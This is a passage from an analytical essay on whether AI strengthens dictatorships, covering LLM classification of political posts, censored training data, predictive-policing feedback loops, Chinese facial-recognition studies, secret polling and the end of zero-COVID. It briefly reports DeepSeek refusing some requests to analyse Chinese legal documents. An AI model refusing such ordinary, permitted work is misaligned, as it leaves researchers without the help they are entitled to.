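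LLMs are good at recognising political content in general. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 500 hand-sorted posts and found it was right 97% of the time. The study then used the model to sort 187 million posts in English and Spanish, and it labelled about 62 million of them political. *Beyond the Link* (2025) found that most of the models it tested closely matched human judgements about which news articles were political, and that several did well when given only the web address.

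A censor's job is hard because the kinds of political posts he needs to remove can change from day to day. *CARO* (2026), a paper on Chinese content moderation, treats politically sensitive posts as one of two especially difficult categories because so many of them are borderline.

LLMs are also trained on a great deal of censored text. Yang (2024) points out in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. Baidu's online encyclopedia has more than 27 million entries, against 1.3 million in Chinese-language Wikipedia. For *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained software on each encyclopedia to learn which words go together. The two versions of the software associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. Software trained on Baidu's encyclopedia may therefore misjudge a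 post about democracy even before a censor gives it any instructions.

Developers can avoid some of this. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a model that has never seen undesirable text may be unable to recognise it, so a government that insists on censorship should apply it after training. Chinese chatbots already work partly this way, with filters outside the model. A company could keep an unfiltered version for its censors and give the public a filtered one. But some restrictions may be in the model itself. Roberts told Truex that when she used DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents, it refused some requests and got other things wrong. A police officer using it on the same documents might have the same trouble.

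Foreign text still can't teach a model everything. Law adds that hiring foreigners to write sensitive examples wouldn't work well either, because understanding Chinese political slang takes deep familiarity with the culture. But LLMs probably weaken Yang's result a good deal when the task is to recognise written criticism, though not when it is to learn how many people are unhappy. In the poll example, a model that understood every post perfectly would still find 3% when the truth was 30%.

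### Mistakes that confirm themselves

Rulers also get information from their own officials, which is the focus of Farrell, Newman and Wallace. An official whose career depends on a number has a reason to adjust it. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Software trained on such numbers will learn to rate the counties with the fewest reported problems as the best run.

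Software that decides where to send inspectors can produce evidence for its own mistakes. Suppose two counties are equally corrupt, and last year inspectors happened to catch 11 officials in the first and 9 in the second. The government has 20 inspectors, each of whom catches one official a year in either county. If the software sends them all to the county with the most recorded cases, they will go to the first. After one year the records will contain 31 cases against 9, and after two years 51 against 9. The software will look more reliable each year, while officials in the second county can steal without worrying about inspectors.

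Pluralistic describes how Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated this by giving 2010 drug arrest data from Oakland, California, to PredPol, a program that tells police where to patrol. The program recommended patrols in a mainly Black, working-class neighbourhood, although a national health survey suggested that people used drugs all over Oakland. When the researchers simulated the resulting arrests and fed them back into the program, its confidence in the mistaken prediction increased.

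The survey exposed the mistake because it didn't depend on the police. A leak or an online complaint can give a ruler a similar outside check, and censorship removes it. Farrell therefore expects biased software to do more damage in dictatorships, where fewer people can openly point out an error. He admits that the 2022 essay made "plausibility claims" and didn't test them. The leaked emails that Pan and Chen studied support the part about officials, since the prefecture kept most complaints about itself from the province. But a ruler could also use an LLM to read the original complaints, as long as people kept posting them.

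Better data might not help if the people around the ruler are afraid to use it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression protects a dictator now but gives him more to lose later. He therefore starts to choose appointees more for loyalty than competence, and makes worse decisions. An accurate report from a machine wouldn't help if the loyal minister who received it thought it safer not to mention it.

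### Cameras and quieter streets

The most careful evidence that AI strengthens a dictatorship comes from a study of facial recognition, *AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). Cao, Li and Yue later used the same title for their audit of censorship software. The 2023 study used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

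Police bought more facial recognition software in the three months after local unrest, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it. Departments that had bought more of the software later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

It is harder to tell whether the software prevented protests. Police buy it where people protest, so a simple comparison between cities would make it look as if the software caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. Suppose good weather adds ten protests a month in a city with no facial recognition and only six in a similar city with a lot of it. The difference would suggest that the software kept some people at home.

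One study found that weather favouring unrest led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition than in places where they had bought less. AI that other government departments had bought made no such difference, so the result probably isn't just due to richer or better-run cities buying more technology.

Beraja and colleagues found that firms were producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, two years after their first police contract in an area with above-average unrest. These firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can support each other, but they don't think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

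The unrest data come from GDELT, a project that compiles events from news reports. If police forces that bought cameras also became better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the fall in recorded unrest would come from reduced reporting.

Even if the fall in protests was entirely real, it doesn't show that rulers became better informed. A government learns from protests that people are angry enough to take a risk, and if cameras keep those people at home, their city looks much like one where nobody is angry. Beraja and colleagues measured control, while Yang measured how well software recognises opinions, so both can be right. Facial recognition also largely avoids Yang's problem because it needs pictures of people's faces, which the state has, rather than examples of what they think. The problem would return if the police wanted software to predict which people with no record were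 about to protest.

### Asking people privately

A ruler could try to learn what people think without letting them learn one another's views. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments do this by running opinion polls that only officials may read, or by setting up petition systems. But people may lie to a pollster for the same reasons they lie in public.

Statisticians have a method for polling people who are afraid to answer honestly. The pollster asks people whether they are unhappy with the government, but first has each of them toss a coin in secret. Those who get heads say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails tell the truth. If 30% are unhappy, about 65% will say yes (all of the half who got heads, plus 30% of the other half). The pollster subtracts 50 and doubles the rest to get 30%. A "yes" doesn't expose anyone, because the coin may have come up heads. The method would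 give a ruler a good estimate if people trusted it, but frightened people might still say no, especially on a phone they think the police can read.

Monitoring social media is cheaper, and China's ruling party hires companies to do it so that it can spot trouble before it spreads, according to the July 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) suggests that China has solved the dilemma, because the internet informs the central government while censorship keeps people from using it to organise.

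That solution depends on people continuing to post, and Doctorow points out that even those who aren't afraid have little reason to write posts that software will block. Suppose 1,000 people complain about school food in the first year, and each year 30% of those still complaining give up because their posts vanish. After five years, 168 are left. The government's software would show that complaints had fallen by 83%, and an official might take credit for the apparent improvement.

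Silent censorship could slow this decline, because someone who doesn't know his post is invisible may write another. A ruler would then benefit both from learning of the complaint and from hiding it from other citizens. This probably wouldn't work forever, since people also give up when nobody ever replies.

Hotlines also depend on people being willing to call, and many who would call about a broken streetlight wouldn't call about the mayor. The speed and accuracy figures that cities publish for their automated hotlines cover only the calls people make, and they can't show whether callers now say things they used to say online.

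### Who is angry and who is to blame

These substitutes tell a ruler different things. The table compares them with leaks and satire, using the school as the example.

| Source | Who is angry | Which official failed | Whether people know that others know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition at the school gate | The parents who came | No | Only among those present |
| A hotline call | The caller | Often, if local officials pass it on | No |
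| A secret poll | How many people, but not which | Rarely | No |
| Software that reads every post | Those who still post | Sometimes, as an accusation | Partly, from shares and replies |
| The leaked invoices | No | Yes, with evidence | Once people share them |
| The lobster cartoon, forwarded across town | Roughly how many people | Yes, without evidence | Yes |

AI is better at identifying critics than at checking whether their complaints are true. If forty parents gather at a school gate to accuse the headmaster of eating lobster at the school's expense, AI can name them within minutes, which would once have taken a team of officers. The proof of the theft is an invoice in a kitchen office. Software could find it if the school's accounts were online and accurate, but a headmaster who steals has a reason to keep them offline and falsify them. Leaks can expose him because they come from people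 who can compare the accounts with what they saw.

The third column is about publicity, which affects what a ruler does as well as what he knows. Anyone in Beijing could have read Li Wenliang's reprimand once he posted it, but investigators went to Wuhan only after his death a week later, when a great many people were angry and could see that others were too. The leadership learned nothing new about the reprimand that day, but his death was itself a new fact, so the case doesn't prove that publicity made the difference.

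If software deletes the cartoon before anyone sees it, the parents never find out that they agree with one another. The headmaster's superiors then have less to fear, and less reason to act on what they learn from monitoring. A ruler who wanted honest headmasters would have to discipline them without this pressure. Pan and Chen suggest that superiors sometimes prefer not to know.

Rulers also need information about people at the top. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, points out that managing threats from the elite requires credible information about its members' intentions, while managing threats from below requires information about public grievances. Cameras and hotlines such as 12345 mostly provide the second kind. A hotline is unlikely to reveal a minister's plot against the leader, though his messages might if he is careless.

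A commenter on Farrell's article doubted that any of this matters much to a regime like China's. The commenter argued that the party has ruled since 1949 with local reports and informants, and has never needed especially good data about public opinion. In the commenter's view, it can also rely on a loyal elite, close ties to the army and a weak civil society.

This is a good argument about whether a ruler stays in power. A badly informed ruler can keep power, as Mao did after the Great Leap Forward, during which officials exaggerated harvests and tens of millions starved. Citizens suffered most from his ignorance. AI may therefore make a dictatorship more secure but worse governed. It would improve the ruler's information about his opponents while his information about his own officials got worse, unless he also used AI to check on them. The predictions that began with Harari and Farrell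 conflict less than they seem to, because Harari's is more plausible for the first column of the table and Farrell's for the other two.

### The end of zero-COVID

China's sudden abandonment of its "zero-COVID" policy looks like the act of a government that had stopped hearing bad news. It is also the main example of the "threshold whiplash" that Anastasopoulos and Lian predict. They say such whiplash ends with propaganda to repair the damage.

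For nearly three years, local officials in China enforced strict lockdowns, partly through health codes that could confine people to their homes. In October 2022, banners on a Beijing bridge attacked the country's "dictator". Crowds protested with blank sheets of paper in late November, and on 7 December the government announced its largest easing of restrictions since the epidemic began. State media stopped talking about a "people's war" and began advising people to look after themselves.

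The order of events fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. The government said that the virus had weakened, and Omicron was spreading so fast that lockdowns might have failed however strictly officials enforced them. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention the strain on the economy and on the officials who ran the system. The government had also shortened quarantine on 11 November, about two weeks before the blank-paper protests, so the protests can't have caused that first step, though they may well have hastened the second.

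It is also unclear whether censorship had left the leadership unaware of people's anger. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes a movement against lockdowns that grew over months, across the country, despite heavy censorship and surveillance. If so, the government had plenty of warning. It may have underestimated the anger because local officials played it down, or it may have known and decided that the policy was worth it. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, and only the first would support the idea that repression had kept the government uninformed.

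The government also didn't relax its control of speech when it lifted the lockdowns. The authorities detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as tightening politically while relaxing administratively, so the lockdown reversal is poor evidence of whiplash in censorship.

A list of the dates when platforms changed their filters would be a better test, because it would show whether censors loosened after a public backlash or only tightened before anniversaries and relaxed afterwards. China's internet regulator may hold part of this list. Since March 2022 it has required major platforms to register details of any recommendation system that could influence public opinion, and to update the entry when the system changes.
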